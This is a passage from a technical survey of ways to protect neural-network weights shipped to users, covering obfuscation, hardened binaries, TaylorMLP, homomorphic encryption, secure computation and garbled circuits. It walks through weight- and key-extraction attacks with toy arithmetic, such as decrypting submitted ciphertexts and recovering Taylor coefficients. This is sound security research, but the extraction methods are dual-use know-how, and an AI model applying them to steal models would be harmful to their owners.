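4. Shortcut injection adds false connections between layers.
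5. Extra layer injection adds false layers.

The rewritten library skips the false entries, so the model's outputs stay the same. Zhou and colleagues found no difference in output on 1,000 random inputs to each of ten models, including a fruit recogniser and a skin cancer detector taken from real apps. With 20 false shortcuts and 20 false layers, the models ran about 1% slower and used 20% more memory. The library needs separate code for every renamed layer, which made the apps 3.2 to 59.8 MB larger.

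Zhou and colleagues tested security with three programs that convert models to other formats, one that reads the model file directly, and the Smart App Attack, which searches the web for a public model resembling the target. Each tool succeeded on at least eight of the ten unprotected models, but none succeeded on any model with all five disguises.

However, renaming alone was enough to stop the three converters and the file reader on every model. A converter that stops at an unknown layer name never looks for the weights, so these four results are weak evidence of how renaming would hold up against a determined attacker. The Smart App Attack was a better test. It still matched eight models after renaming, as many as before. Moving the weights into the library reduced that to two.

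Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reverse engineer the rewritten library, though they expect this to take a lot of manual work. They recommend protecting the library with ordinary code obfuscation, but they did not test how long it would withstand reverse engineering.

### Hardened machine code

An owner can also compile the whole model into a stand-alone program, leaving no model file to find. An attacker then has to work out which piece of code performs which operation. *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four general-purpose obfuscators could stop an attacker from doing this.

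Such obfuscators scramble the order of the code, add branches that the program never takes, and replace simple integer arithmetic with convoluted equivalents. These tricks do little to protect a neural network. The network performs the same steps whatever the input, so a single run on random numbers executes nearly all of its code. Its arithmetic mostly uses floating-point numbers, to which the integer tricks do not apply. The compiler also puts each operation in its own function, so an attacker can see where one operation ends and the next begins.

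One attack recorded what each function read and wrote, and recovered the type and dimensions of 98.5% of the operations in six obfuscated models. All 24 failures occurred because the recording exceeded a one-terabyte limit. One of the obfuscators, Tigress, made the models 194 to 633 times slower. Another, Loki, made two small models more than 1,700 times slower, and the other four never finished a run.

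Zhong and colleagues then built NeuroShield, which makes three changes designed for neural networks. It merges several operations into one function, which removes the boundaries between them. It adds fake operations that run only if a chosen value inside the network falls outside the range seen in training. It also reorders loops so that no part of the output is complete until late in the calculation. The same attack then recovered 1 of 33 functions in the three image models and 201 of 426 in the three language models. The language models were less well protected because their layers connect in ways that are harder to merge.

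NeuroShield slowed the models by only 8% to 36% but made their program files up to three times as large. It can also change a model's answers, because an unusual but genuine input may trigger a fake operation. This happened on 4% of the test inputs to ESM, a model for proteins, and its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.0%. The accuracy of the other five models fell by less than half a percentage point. Zhong and colleagues recommend widening the allowed ranges by about 50%.

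These results apply only partly when the attacker is the model owner's customer. The attack fed random numbers to each function, which sent execution into the fake branches. Zhong and colleagues argue that attackers seldom know what valid inputs look like, but a customer who bought a program for reading X-rays has many valid X-rays to use. Running the whole program on one of them would normally execute the genuine operations.

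The success rates also count only the types and dimensions of operations. The weights still sit together in one block of memory.

### What a running model has to reveal

An obfuscated model has to give the same answers as the original. Huang and colleagues point out that its hidden pieces must therefore combine into the original function whenever someone runs it. At that moment the processor works with either the true weights or numbers that produce the same results. Obfuscation can make those numbers hard to recognise, but in ordinary software it cannot prevent the user from seeing them.

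Huang and colleagues report that the group behind ModelObfuscator later found that it could not withstand dynamic instrumentation, which adds code to a program to report what it does as it runs. The group responded with DynaMO, which transforms the weights of one operation and undoes the effect in another, so that neither contains the original weights by itself. This reduced the share of weights that an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%, but used 28% more memory.

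A thief may not need the weights that stay hidden. If two transformed operations together do what the originals did, the thief can copy both and use them as they are. The rescaled units in the earlier two-unit network were interchangeable in the same way.

A tool called MMGuard instead ties the weights to one app. It stores them in altered form, and the app restores them with a key derived from its signature and the owner's. A model copied into a different app gives useless answers. MMGuard worked on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to app startup. But the code that derives the key runs on the phone, where the user can examine or change it. Hiding any of the values in the calculation from the user requires moving part of it off the user's processor or into an enclave.

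### Taylor coefficients in place of weights

TaylorMLP, the deliberately slow release format, is meant to keep the original weights off the user's machine. The developer instead publishes other numbers that give nearly the same answers.

It changes the feed-forward layers of a language model. A unit in such a layer receives a sum z, adds a constant b, applies a smooth function A, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight w. Its contribution to the output is w × A(z + b). TaylorMLP hides b and w using a Taylor series, which approximates a smooth function near a chosen point from its value and derivatives at that point. The owner picks a reference value z₀ in the middle of the range that z covers on sample inputs, and publishes it with these coefficients:

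```
θ₀ = w × A(z₀ + b)
θ₁ = w × A′(z₀ + b)
θ₂ = w × A″(z₀ + b) / 2
θ₃ = w × A‴(z₀ + b) / 6
...
```

To run the model, the user computes θ₀ + θ₁(z − z₀) + θ₂(z − z₀)² + … for every unit and every output. Each extra term makes the answer more accurate and the calculation slower.

Neither b nor w appears in the published list, but w is only a factor that all the coefficients share. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* uses this to recover both. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels w:

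2θ₂ / θ₁ = A″(z₀ + b) / A′(z₀ + b)

The function A is public, so b is the only unknown in this equation. Suppose A is the sigmoid function, for which A″/A′ equals 1 − 2A, and the owner has published θ₁ = 0.8 and θ₂ = −0.24. The ratio is then −0.48/0.8 = −0.6, so A(z₀ + b) must be 0.8. The sigmoid equals 0.8 at 1.386, so b is 1.386 minus the published z₀. The sigmoid's slope at that point is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so w = 0.8/0.16 = 5.

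The models that TaylorMLP targets use other smooth functions, GELU and SiLU, for which the attacker has to solve the equation numerically. A ratio may fit more than one value of b, but each additional coefficient provides another equation. An owner who publishes more terms to improve the answers therefore also gives the attacker more information about the same two unknowns.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on six models from the OPT and Llama-2 families, ranging from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They recovered 99.76% to 100% of the weights that TaylorMLP had transformed, counting a weight as recovered if it was within 1% of the original. The few failures came from rounding errors at extreme values. The attack took 20 seconds for the smallest model and under ten minutes for the largest on an ordinary computer with 20 processor cores and no graphics chip. At cloud prices, the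 most expensive recovery cost $0.22.

The attack solves equations that the owner has to publish for the slow version to work. It doesn't exploit a programming mistake or require a recording of the program. After those ten minutes, the user can run the fast model for as long as they like.

### Two decades of white-box ciphers

White-box ciphers also run on the attacker's machine, and they have undergone more public testing than any obfuscator for neural networks. They only have to hide a key, which is 16 bytes in the most common version of AES, so a designer can obfuscate it far more heavily than would be practical for a model's weights.

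In 2002, Chow and colleagues published a version of AES made of lookup tables. In each round, AES combines a data byte x with a key byte k by adding their bits without carrying, written x ⊕ k, and replaces the result using a public substitution S. If the key is fixed, the designer can compute S(x ⊕ k) in advance for all 256 values of x and store the results in a table. Anyone who has this table can recover k, because the entry for x = 0 is S(k) and S can be reversed.

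Chow and colleagues therefore scrambled the output of each table with a secret rearrangement and built the next table to undo it. A single scrambled table reveals nothing about its key byte, because every possible key byte could produce the same table under some rearrangement. Together, the tables take up about 770 KB.

Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi broke the design in 2004 with about 2^30 steps of computation, which an ordinary computer can do easily. They analysed all the tables for one round together, so that the rearrangements inside the round cancelled and only those at its edges remained. Because the structure of AES is public, they could then work out enough about the remaining rearrangements to recover the key. Designers proposed several repairs over the next few years, and cryptanalysts broke those too.

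These attacks required someone to understand the design. In 2016, Bos and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead recover the key from recordings of the running program. AES is public, so for each of the 256 possible values of a key byte, an attacker can calculate what certain intermediate bits would be in each run. The program scrambles those bits, but scrambling small pieces of data seldom removes every statistical trace of them. The bits calculated from the correct value therefore tend to match something in the recordings more closely than the bits calculated from other values. The attack needed between 16 and about 2,000 recorded runs for each of four public implementations of AES or an older cipher, DES.

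Companies responded by keeping their designs secret, and the WhibOx contests tested how much this helped. Designers submitted programs with a hidden key, without explaining how they worked, and anyone could try to extract the key. Attackers broke all 94 programs in the 2017 contest, and only 13 lasted more than a day. The program by Biryukov and Udovenko lasted longest, at 28 days. In 2019, three programs were still unbroken when the contest closed, but Goubin, Rivain and Wang published attacks on all three the following year. The 2021 contest used programs that sign messages, and attackers broke all 97, each within two days.

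This record should worry an owner who relies on similar methods for a model. Specialists designed the ciphers, and they had only a small secret to hide and plenty of space to hide it in. AES expands its key to 176 bytes, so the tables from 2002 take up about 4,400 bytes for each byte of the expanded key. At the same ratio, a model with 7 billion one-byte weights would take up about 31 terabytes. A thief also doesn't have to recover a model exactly, because it usually still works with slightly wrong weights, whereas a single wrong bit makes a key useless.

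Statistical attacks on ciphers rely on the attacker knowing the algorithm exactly, whereas a model's owner may be able to keep its architecture secret. This helps only with unusual models, since so many products build on a public one.

### When a delay is enough

Obfuscation that is eventually broken may still be useful if breaking it takes long enough. The program that lasted 28 days in 2017 could have protected a payment app that replaces its key every week, provided that the attacker had to start again with each new key. Regularly replacing a model gives less protection, because a stolen copy of last month's version keeps working. Delaying an attacker helps most when the model loses its value quickly, such as one trained to spot the current season's payment fraud.

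The cost of extraction can similarly protect a model that is cheap to train. Suppose a specialist charges $1,000 a day and needs 20 working days to extract a model, for a total of $20,000. A thief gains nothing by stealing a model that costs $5,000 to train, but a $20,000 extraction cost won't protect one that costs $5 million. Even the cheaper model could be worth stealing if the thief can sell copies to several buyers.

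Published measurements allow rough estimates of what some attacks cost, excluding the labour of devising them. The strongest example of delay is Tigress, which raised the time to analyse three image models from 38 minutes to 161 hours in Zhong and colleagues' tests. At the server price Yang and colleagues used, $1.44 an hour, 161 hours costs about $230, although the two groups used different machines. One of the three models recognises handwritten digits and has only 24 KB of weights, so anyone could train a replacement for much less than $230. Tigress also makes the program run about 200 times slower for every customer, while the attacker pays for the analysis only once.

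For TaylorMLP, the comparison is much worse for the owner. Meta reported that training the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 took 368,640 GPU hours. At $1 an hour, this would cost about $370,000, or 1.7 million times the $0.22 it cost to recover the transformed weights.

An owner also has to expect the protection to fail after release. Yang and colleagues note that a developer who has published a model in TaylorMLP's format cannot easily switch to another scheme, because users already have the file. Nobody can revoke leaked weights the way a payment company can cancel a leaked key and issue a new one.

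## Computing on encrypted weights

To avoid such leaks, an owner could use homomorphic encryption to keep readable weights off the user's machine. The user receives encrypted weights, runs the model with them and gets an encrypted answer, which the user must ask the owner to decrypt.

### Who holds the key

Most research on encrypted AI aims to protect the user's data rather than the model's weights. *Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014) described this arrangement for neural networks. The user encrypts their data with their own key and sends it to the company that has the model. The company computes on the ciphertexts without being able to read them and returns an encrypted prediction that only the user can decrypt. The model is safe from the user only because it never leaves the company's server, where the weights are usually in readable form.

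If the model runs on the user's machine, the model's owner has to hold the key instead. *Security for Distributed Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed encrypting the trained weights and distributing the encrypted network to untrusted machines. Intoci, Sav and colleagues built a working version for small networks, *slytHErin* (2023). They suggest using it on phones and smartwatches, or in marketplaces where customers test a model on their own data before buying it.

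Cheng and colleagues include this approach among their designs for OML and call it perfectly secure, although too slow for large language models. Their version has five steps:

1. The owner generates a public key for encryption and a secret key for decryption.
2. The owner rewrites the model as a circuit of additions and multiplications, replacing functions such as ReLU with polynomials that approximate them.
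3. The owner encrypts the weights and publishes them with the circuit.
4. The user runs the circuit on his input x and gets an encrypted answer.
5. The user sends this answer to the owner with a token for h(x), the digest of his input. The owner decrypts the answer only if the token is valid.

This scheme checks the token on the owner's server, so the user cannot delete the check as he can with the signature lock. A copy of the encrypted model is also useless without the owner's help. However, the model no longer works offline, and the user can still see its architecture because he has to know which operations to perform.

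### One encrypted layer in small numbers

A toy version of encryption based on Learning with Errors shows how the user can calculate with weights he cannot read. All arithmetic keeps only the last three digits, so 1,016 becomes 16 and −1 becomes 999. The owner's secret key is 37. To encrypt a weight w, the owner picks a random number a and a small error e, and computes

b = a × 37 + 20 × w + e

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). To decrypt it, the owner computes b − a × 37, divides by 20 and rounds. Rounding removes the error if it is smaller than 10.

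Suppose a layer has two weights, 3 and 2, and the user's input is (4, 5). The layer should output 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22.

- For the weight 3, the owner picks a = 213 and e = 1. Then b = 7,881 + 60 + 1 = 7,942, so the ciphertext is (213, 942).
- For the weight 2, the owner picks a = 641 and e = −1. Then b = 23,717 + 40 − 1 = 23,756, so the ciphertext is (641, 756).
- The user multiplies the first pair by 4 and the second by 5, and adds them. He gets (4,057, 7,548), which becomes (57, 548).
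- The owner computes 548 − 57 × 37 = −1,561, which becomes 439. Dividing by 20 gives 21.95, which rounds to 22.

Anyone could break this toy by trying all 1,000 keys. In a real scheme, the key is a list of thousands of numbers.

Later layers are harder to compute than the first. The user knows the input, but the first layer's output is encrypted, so in the second layer he has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts. Each multiplication makes the error larger. The user has to run a slow procedure called bootstrapping before the error becomes too large for correct decryption. Bootstrapping replaces the ciphertext with a new one that encrypts the same value with less error.

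### Why the owner cannot decrypt everything users send

The user can abuse step 5 by submitting one of the encrypted weights instead of an answer. If he sends (213, 942), the owner computes 942 − 213 × 37, which becomes 61, and returns 3, the first weight. The user has to pay for a token, but the token is tied only to the digest of an input, not to the ciphertext sent with it.

The user can get past a check against the list of published ciphertexts by altering a ciphertext before submitting it. Adding 140 to the second number turns (213, 942) into (213, 82), which is not on the list. The owner decrypts this pair to 10, and the user subtracts 7 to get the weight.

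The user can even recover the key. Suppose he submits (20, 0), which doesn't encrypt anything in the model. The owner computes 0 − 20 × 37 = −740, which becomes 260, and returns 13. If the user knows the key is less than 50, he can subtract 13 from 50 to get 37. Practical schemes also use small keys, often lists of −1, 0 and 1, so one or a few malformed ciphertexts can reveal the whole key. The user can then decrypt every weight without the owner's help.

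These attacks are even harder to spot if the user wants to keep his answers private. Intoci and colleagues let him hide the answer before he sends it. In the toy scheme, he picks a random number from 0 to 49, say 31, and adds 20 × 31 to the second number of his ciphertext. The owner decrypts the result and gets 3, because 22 + 31 = 53 and the toy scheme wraps around to 0 after 49. The user subtracts 31 and adds 50 to recover his answer, 22. The owner sees a random number whether the ciphertext contained a genuine answer, a weight or part of the key.

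If the owner knew the input, it could run the model itself and compare answers, but then the user might as well have sent his data to an ordinary server. In another version of the scheme by Cheng and colleagues, the owner sees the input and encrypts it for the user, and this ciphertext serves as the token. They acknowledge the loss of privacy and suggest encrypting the input in an enclave, but the user could still submit an encrypted weight for decryption.

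Intoci and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that both sides follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can from it. That may be reasonable between a hospital and its supplier, but an owner who trusted every user to follow the rules would have little need for encrypted weights. Cheng and colleagues let the owner require a proof of proper use, but the proof is optional, and the scheme does not protect the model without it.

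### Proving that the answer came from the model

The owner needs to know that a ciphertext is the result of the agreed computation. Verifiable homomorphic encryption provides this assurance by adding a proof to the encrypted result. In most research on the subject, a server uses such a proof to convince its client. For a model on the user's machine, the user has to convince the owner:

1. The user runs the model on the encrypted weights and masks the encrypted answer.
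2. He produces a zero-knowledge proof of three facts. He knows an input whose digest matches the token, running the published circuit on this input and the published weights gives a certain ciphertext, and the ciphertext he is submitting is a masked version of it.
3. The owner checks the token and the proof, decrypts the ciphertext and returns the masked answer.

The proof reveals neither the input nor the mask. A submitted weight or malformed ciphertext fails the check unless the user can forge a proof. The user can still collect genuine answers and train a surrogate model on them.

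Such proofs require a lot of computation because the usual proof systems and homomorphic encryption use different kinds of arithmetic. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026) covers proofs for CKKS, the scheme behind most encrypted AI, and notes that one element of its number system can take up 100 to 600 KB, so the computation to be proved is much larger than the original. According to *DataSeal* (2024), general zero-knowledge proofs make the computation take about 600 times longer than with encryption alone, and decoding and checking the result about 400 times longer. For every answer from a local model, the user would have to run the longer computation and the owner would have to decode and check the result.

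Cascudo and colleagues have made it much faster to prove computations on ciphertexts. Their previous method needed an estimated 25 seconds on 48 processor threads to prove a single multiplication. Combining measurements with estimates, they now expect a proof for a small neural network with 48 to 192 such multiplications to take minutes on one thread. Part of the proof also shrinks from about 6.5 GB to 163 MB. But these networks allow only two multiplications in sequence, whereas a language model has dozens of layers, each with many.

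Researchers have also looked for ways to check a result with less computation. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) examines such schemes against an attacker who has only the public values needed to compute on ciphertexts and cannot see decrypted results. A paying user is in a stronger position than this attacker because he receives decrypted results.

### Genuine answers can leak the key

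Even a user who follows the rules may be able to recover the key if the owner uses an approximate scheme such as CKKS. Such schemes leave the encryption error in the answer, much as ordinary computer arithmetic leaves rounding error. In the toy example, the user would receive 21.95 instead of 22, and could work out that the owner's calculation gave 439 before division.

This is enough to find the key. The user knows that his ciphertext was (57, 548), so 548 − 57 × key must end in 439, which means 57 × key ends in 109. Multiplying both sides by 193 isolates the key, because 57 × 193 = 11,001 ends in 001. The other side becomes 109 × 193 = 21,037, which ends in 037, so the key is 37.

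Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that the same idea works against CKKS. The key is a long list of unknowns, but one ciphertext provides thousands of equations for them. The attacker doesn't have to send a malformed ciphertext, so requiring a proof that he ran the model correctly does not stop him. The decryption protocol of Intoci and colleagues uses CKKS, and their description does not mention any protection against this attack. The protocol may therefore fail to keep the model's weights secret even from users who are merely curious.

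The remedy is noise flooding, in which the owner adds random noise to an answer before releasing it. The noise is much larger than the error left by the computation, so every equation the user can write down again contains an unknown error, as in Learning with Errors. This makes the answer less precise or requires larger ciphertexts to make room for the noise.

The owner also has to add enough noise to hide the largest error a computation could produce. In 2024, Guo and colleagues recovered keys from systems that added only enough noise for the typical error. A proof of correct computation helps because it prevents the user from submitting a ciphertext with an unusually large error. An exact scheme that rounds its answers, like the toy example, avoids the basic attack. But Cheon and colleagues showed in 2024 that even exact schemes can leak the key if they occasionally decrypt a result incorrectly.

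### Computing together instead

Secure two-party computation lets the owner and the user run the model together without the owner revealing the weights or the user revealing the input. The weights stay with the owner, so the user never has an encrypted copy to attack.

The two sides split every intermediate value into random shares. Take the layer with weights 3 and 2 again, keeping only remainders after division by 50. The user encrypts his input (4, 5) with his own key and sends it to the owner. The owner multiplies the encrypted input by the weights, subtracts a random number, here 31, from the encrypted result, and sends it back. The layer's output is 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22, so the user decrypts 41, which has the same remainder as 22 − 31 = −9. The user's share is 41 and the owner's is 31. Each share looks random by itself, but their sum is 72, which has the remainder 22.

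The next layer starts from these shares. Functions such as ReLU need special protocols in which the two sides exchange messages to compute new shares without revealing the old ones. The owner sends its share of the answer to the user only at the end.

This gives the owner control over each use, because it can refuse to take part. But both sides have to stay online and exchange data at every layer, so the user loses offline use and fast local answers. The model effectively becomes a remote service that cannot see the user's data. The basic protocols also assume that both sides follow the rules, and protecting against cheating requires more computation and communication.

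*Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists times for two interactive systems running LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. BumbleBee took 832.2 seconds and PUMA took 200. PUMA is faster because it adds a third party, which must not collude with either of the others.

Letting the user compute the difficult functions himself is faster and more accurate, but it exposes the model. The server does the multiplications on encrypted data, and the user decrypts the result of each layer, applies the function and encrypts the output. He therefore sees the inputs and outputs of each group of multiplications and can find the weights by solving linear equations. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 independent examples are enough.

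*Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own system and states that keeping the weights on the server cannot protect them from a determined client. *CipherGenome* (2026), a faster system for DNA sequences, also leaves these functions to the client, so the same kind of attack would probably work on it.

### What encrypted inference costs

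Most recent measurements are for models whose weights the server can read. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, encrypt only the user's prompt and state that they do not try to protect the weights. They also report earlier results by Park and colleagues for Llama-2-7B. *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads the work over several graphics chips and runs BERT-Base, a language model with about 110 million parameters.

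| System | Model and input | Hardware | Time | Weights encrypted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intoci and colleagues | Digit classifier, about 1 million weights, 585 images | 12-core processor | 2,700 s | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 s | No |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 4,096 tokens, of which 128 encrypted | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s | No |
| *TurboFHE* | BERT-Base | Eight RTX 5090s | 8.1 s | Unclear |
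| *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* | 12-layer DNA model, 103 tokens | One A100-class chip, with client help | 1.86 hours | No, kept on server |
| *CipherGenome* | DNA model, 1,024 tokens | Two H100s, with client help | 6.85 s | No, kept on server |

In this table, a token is a piece of text or DNA that the model processes as one unit, not an authorisation from the owner.

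The times are not directly comparable. CipherGenome's 6.85 seconds is the best case, with both sides' chips in the same laboratory. The two sides exchange 8.94 MB per token, or about 9.2 GB for the whole input. Over a 100 Mbps home connection, the transfer alone would take about 12 minutes.

Accuracy suffers less than speed. Intoci and colleagues' 50-layer network lost about two percentage points of accuracy. Fan and colleagues found that replacing Llama's functions with polynomials raised its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 12.67 to 12.79. They measured this without encryption, on only 1,016 tokens, and report no perplexity for the encrypted model. In a separate test with one prompt, all three encrypted runs predicted the expected next token.

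Cheng and colleagues say homomorphic encryption often makes a model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. The new measurements made with readable weights fall within this range. Without encryption, an H100 should process 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B in roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds, so the 366 seconds measured by Fan and colleagues is about 20,000 to 40,000 times longer. BERT-Base normally takes a few milliseconds on one chip, so TurboFHE is a few thousand times slower even on eight chips.

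The digit classifier is the only case here with encrypted weights. An ordinary processor could probably classify its 585 images in 10 to 100 milliseconds, which would make the encrypted version about 27,000 to 270,000 times slower. The upper end of that estimate is above Cheng and colleagues' range. A user with a single image might have to wait almost as long as for the full batch. On a smaller network with unencrypted weights, Intoci and colleagues needed 3.7 seconds for one image and 4.08 seconds for 83.

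Encrypting the weights instead of the data added only about 8% to the classifier's running time. The increase may be larger for a language model, because systems with readable weights can use shortcuts that encryption rules out. *AEGIS* (2026), for example, prepares the weights in advance, which cuts one step of BERT from 354 to 270 seconds.

Storage would be another obstacle. With the settings of Fan and colleagues, a full-size ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and takes up about 39 MB, or nearly 1,200 bytes per number. The 8 billion weights of Llama-3-8B would fill about 9.5 TB, compared with 16 GB unencrypted. The owner could use smaller ciphertexts for weights that need fewer further multiplications, but even the smallest useful ones would take up about 500 GB in total.

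Text generation multiplies the delay, because the model needs each new token before it can compute the next. With encrypted weights, the user would have to send the owner a decryption request for every token. If each token took 366 seconds, a reply of 500 tokens would take about two days. That excludes the proof that the user computed each answer correctly. With the 600-fold overhead that *DataSeal* gives for general proofs, a single token would take about 61 hours.

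## Per-use authorisation, one-time programs and copying

An owner who has to decrypt every answer must stay online for as long as anyone uses the model. It would be more convenient to ship the encrypted model once, along with something that lets the user read the answers. Such a scheme would meet four conditions:

1. After delivery, the user needs nothing more from the owner.
2. The user can run the model on any number of inputs.
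3. The answers are readable.
4. Everything runs on ordinary hardware, which the user can inspect and copy.

### Why such a scheme is an obfuscator

The package P is everything the user receives, including the encrypted weights, any keys and the instructions for using them. P consists of ordinary data and turns every input x into the model's output M(x) without outside help, so it is a program that computes the same function as the model M. A compiler that turns M into such a program and is meant to hide how it works is an obfuscator, whatever cryptography it uses.

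The limits on obfuscation therefore apply to the scheme. It cannot give virtual black-box security for every model, and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) may still leave the valuable part of a model exposed. With either kind of security, the user wins the extraction game by handing over P itself.

An owner can escape these limits by giving up a condition, but some are worth more than others.

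- If the owner stays in contact, it can decrypt each answer, compute jointly with the user, or encode each input before the user runs the model.
- If the answers stay encrypted, homomorphic encryption is enough. This suits a camera that runs the owner's detector and forwards encrypted alarms to the owner, but not a customer who wants to read the result.
- If the hardware is special, a device can refuse to do something twice.
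- Limiting the number of inputs gains little by itself. The user can copy the package and try a different input on the copy, so the limit holds only if the owner fixes the inputs before delivery. It could then simply send the answers.

A limit on inputs becomes useful when combined with special hardware or contact with the owner. Both approaches build on garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s.

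### A garbled AND gate

Take a single gate that computes x AND w, where x is one bit of the user's input and w is one bit of the owner's weights. The owner picks two random 128-bit strings for each wire, called labels. One stands for 0 and the other for 1. The labels are X₀ and X₁ for the input, W₀ and W₁ for the weight, and Z₀ and Z₁ for the output. The owner then encrypts the right output label for each combination:

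| x | w | x AND w | Encrypted entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Z₀, locked with X₀ and W₀ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Z₀, locked with X₀ and W₁ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Z₀, locked with X₁ and W₀ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Z₁, locked with X₁ and W₁ |

The owner shuffles the four encrypted entries and sends them without the other columns. If w is 1, it also sends W₁. A user whose input is 0 gets X₀ through oblivious transfer, a protocol that gives him the label he chooses without revealing his choice to the owner. He tries his two labels on all four entries, and exactly one opens, giving him Z₀. Each entry contains a fixed pattern, so he can recognise when he has decrypted it correctly.

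The user does not know that Z₀ stands for 0, because all labels look random. In a larger circuit, the user uses Z₀ as a key for the next gate and continues this way to the last gate. The owner reveals what the labels mean only for the final output. One set of input labels therefore yields one answer, and the user learns nothing else about the weights.

Suppose the user also gets X₁. He opens another entry and finds Z₁. The two output labels differ, so the weight w must be 1, because both entries would contain Z₀ if w were 0. He doesn't need to know what either output label means, so the same comparison works at gates deep inside the circuit, whose values should stay hidden.

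Labels for two images can be enough to form any other image. An all-black image and an all-white one differ in every bit, so a user who has bought labels for both holds both labels for all 6,272 input bits of a 28 by 28 image.

The owner therefore has to garble the model afresh for every answer. Each gate needs four 16-byte entries, so the first layer of the small digit-recognition network, with about 40 million gates, would need 2.6 GB per image. A language model with 7 billion parameters would need about 180 TB per token. Newer garbling methods make the tables several times smaller, but still far too large to be practical.

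*CRGC* (2022) describes garbled circuits that the user can run repeatedly, up to 20 times faster than those from other garbling libraries. These circuits have what the paper calls predictable input leakage, so an owner whose weights were the hidden input could lose some of them. *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026) builds on this framework for private blocklists, but uses conventional garbling, with a fresh circuit each time, for the final part that produces an output. A circuit that accepts any input and gives readable answers without the owner's help is an obfuscated program, so some leakage is unavoidable in general.

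### Encoding each input

*Reusable Garbled Circuits and Succinct Functional Encryption* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2012) presents the first garbled circuits that stay secure when used on many inputs. The construction's main tool is functional encryption, in which a key reveals only one function of the encrypted data. For example, a mail server could use such a key to check whether an encrypted message is spam without being able to read it.

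Functional encryption hides the data but not necessarily the function. To hide a model, the owner encrypts the weights first and supplies their key along with each input:

1. The owner encrypts the weights with an ordinary secret key s.
2. It makes a functional key for this calculation: take s and x, decrypt the weights with s, run the model on x and output the answer. The user receives the encrypted weights and the functional key once.
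3. For each input x that the user wants to run, the owner encrypts the pair (s, x) and sends it to him. This is the token.
4. The user applies the functional key to the token and gets M(x), but learns neither s nor the weights.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues call this token-based obfuscation. It prevents the main abuse that is possible when the owner decrypts results, where the user submits an encrypted weight instead of an answer. In their scheme, the user runs the calculation under homomorphic encryption, and each token contains a small garbled circuit that can decrypt one result. To use the circuit, he needs the labels that match the bits of his encrypted result, which he gets through attribute-based encryption. In the form described in Vaikuntanathan's lecture slides, this encrypts two messages and reveals only the one selected by a calculation. Here the messages are the two labels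 for a bit, and the calculation is the agreed run of the model. The user gets no labels for any other ciphertext, so he doesn't have to prove to the owner that his ciphertext came from the agreed run.

Security follows from the assumption that Learning with Errors is hard even for attackers with a great deal of computing time. The guarantee covers every circuit up to a depth fixed in advance, and it holds even if the user chooses inputs after studying what he received. It also covers the programs that Barak and colleagues proved unobfuscatable. Their attack needs to run the released program on an input that the attacker does not yet know. Here the owner must encode the actual input, not just sign its digest, so the user can't get a token for an input he doesn't know.

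This also means the owner sees every input, which removes one of the main reasons for running a model locally. The two sides could instead compute the token by secure two-party computation, which hides x from the owner but requires more messages and computation.

The work of making a token grows with the length of the input and the answer and with the depth of the circuit, but not with the number of gates. Making a token could in theory take much less work than running a large model, but it takes more than running a small one. Encrypting the 6,272 bits of an image one by one with a key of 600 numbers alone takes about 3.8 million multiplications, whereas running the whole digit-recognition network takes about 100,000. For a language model, the owner would have to encode the text again for each new piece of the reply, unless the circuit computed the entire reply.

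Storage is less of an obstacle in theory. Gentry, Gorbunov and colleagues (2013), in *How to Compress (Reusable) Garbled Circuits*, reduced the reusable garbled circuit to the size of the original circuit plus a term that depends on the circuit's depth and the security parameter. All earlier garbling schemes, including those for a single use, multiplied the circuit's size. The added term can still be enormous, as with iO. *Half-Moon Cookie* considers many reusable schemes impractical because they depend on computationally demanding tools such as fully homomorphic encryption.

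### Removing the owner from token-based obfuscation

The owner could go offline if the user could make his own tokens. Shipping a token for every possible input is infeasible, but functional keys can generate the tokens.

The owner encrypts the model together with an empty string. The first functional key turns this ciphertext into two others, one for inputs that start with 0 and one for inputs that start with 1. The user keeps the one that matches the first bit of his input x. The next key adds another bit in the same way. After n steps, he has an encryption of the model together with x, and a final key turns it into M(x). One ciphertext and n + 1 keys therefore work for all 2ⁿ possible inputs.

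All four conditions now hold, so the result is an obfuscator. Ananth and Jain, and independently Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan, proved in 2015 that constructions like this one achieve iO. The functional encryption must be general enough for a key to run the encryption algorithm itself. It must also be compact, meaning that the computation needed to encrypt grows much more slowly than the size of the function the key computes.

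The scheme of Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues isn't compact, because its ciphertexts grow with the length of the answer. Each ciphertext in the chain has to produce two more, so it would be at least twice as long as the next one. For a 64-bit input, the first would be at least 2⁶⁴ times as long as the last. Learning with Errors is enough for token-based obfuscation, but nobody has built compact functional encryption for all functions from that assumption alone. An owner who wants to go offline therefore has to rely on the newer assumptions behind iO, which also requires far more computation.

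### Why software cannot count its own uses

Token-based obfuscation limits how many different inputs the user can run but, as with the signature lock, he can reuse and share his tokens.

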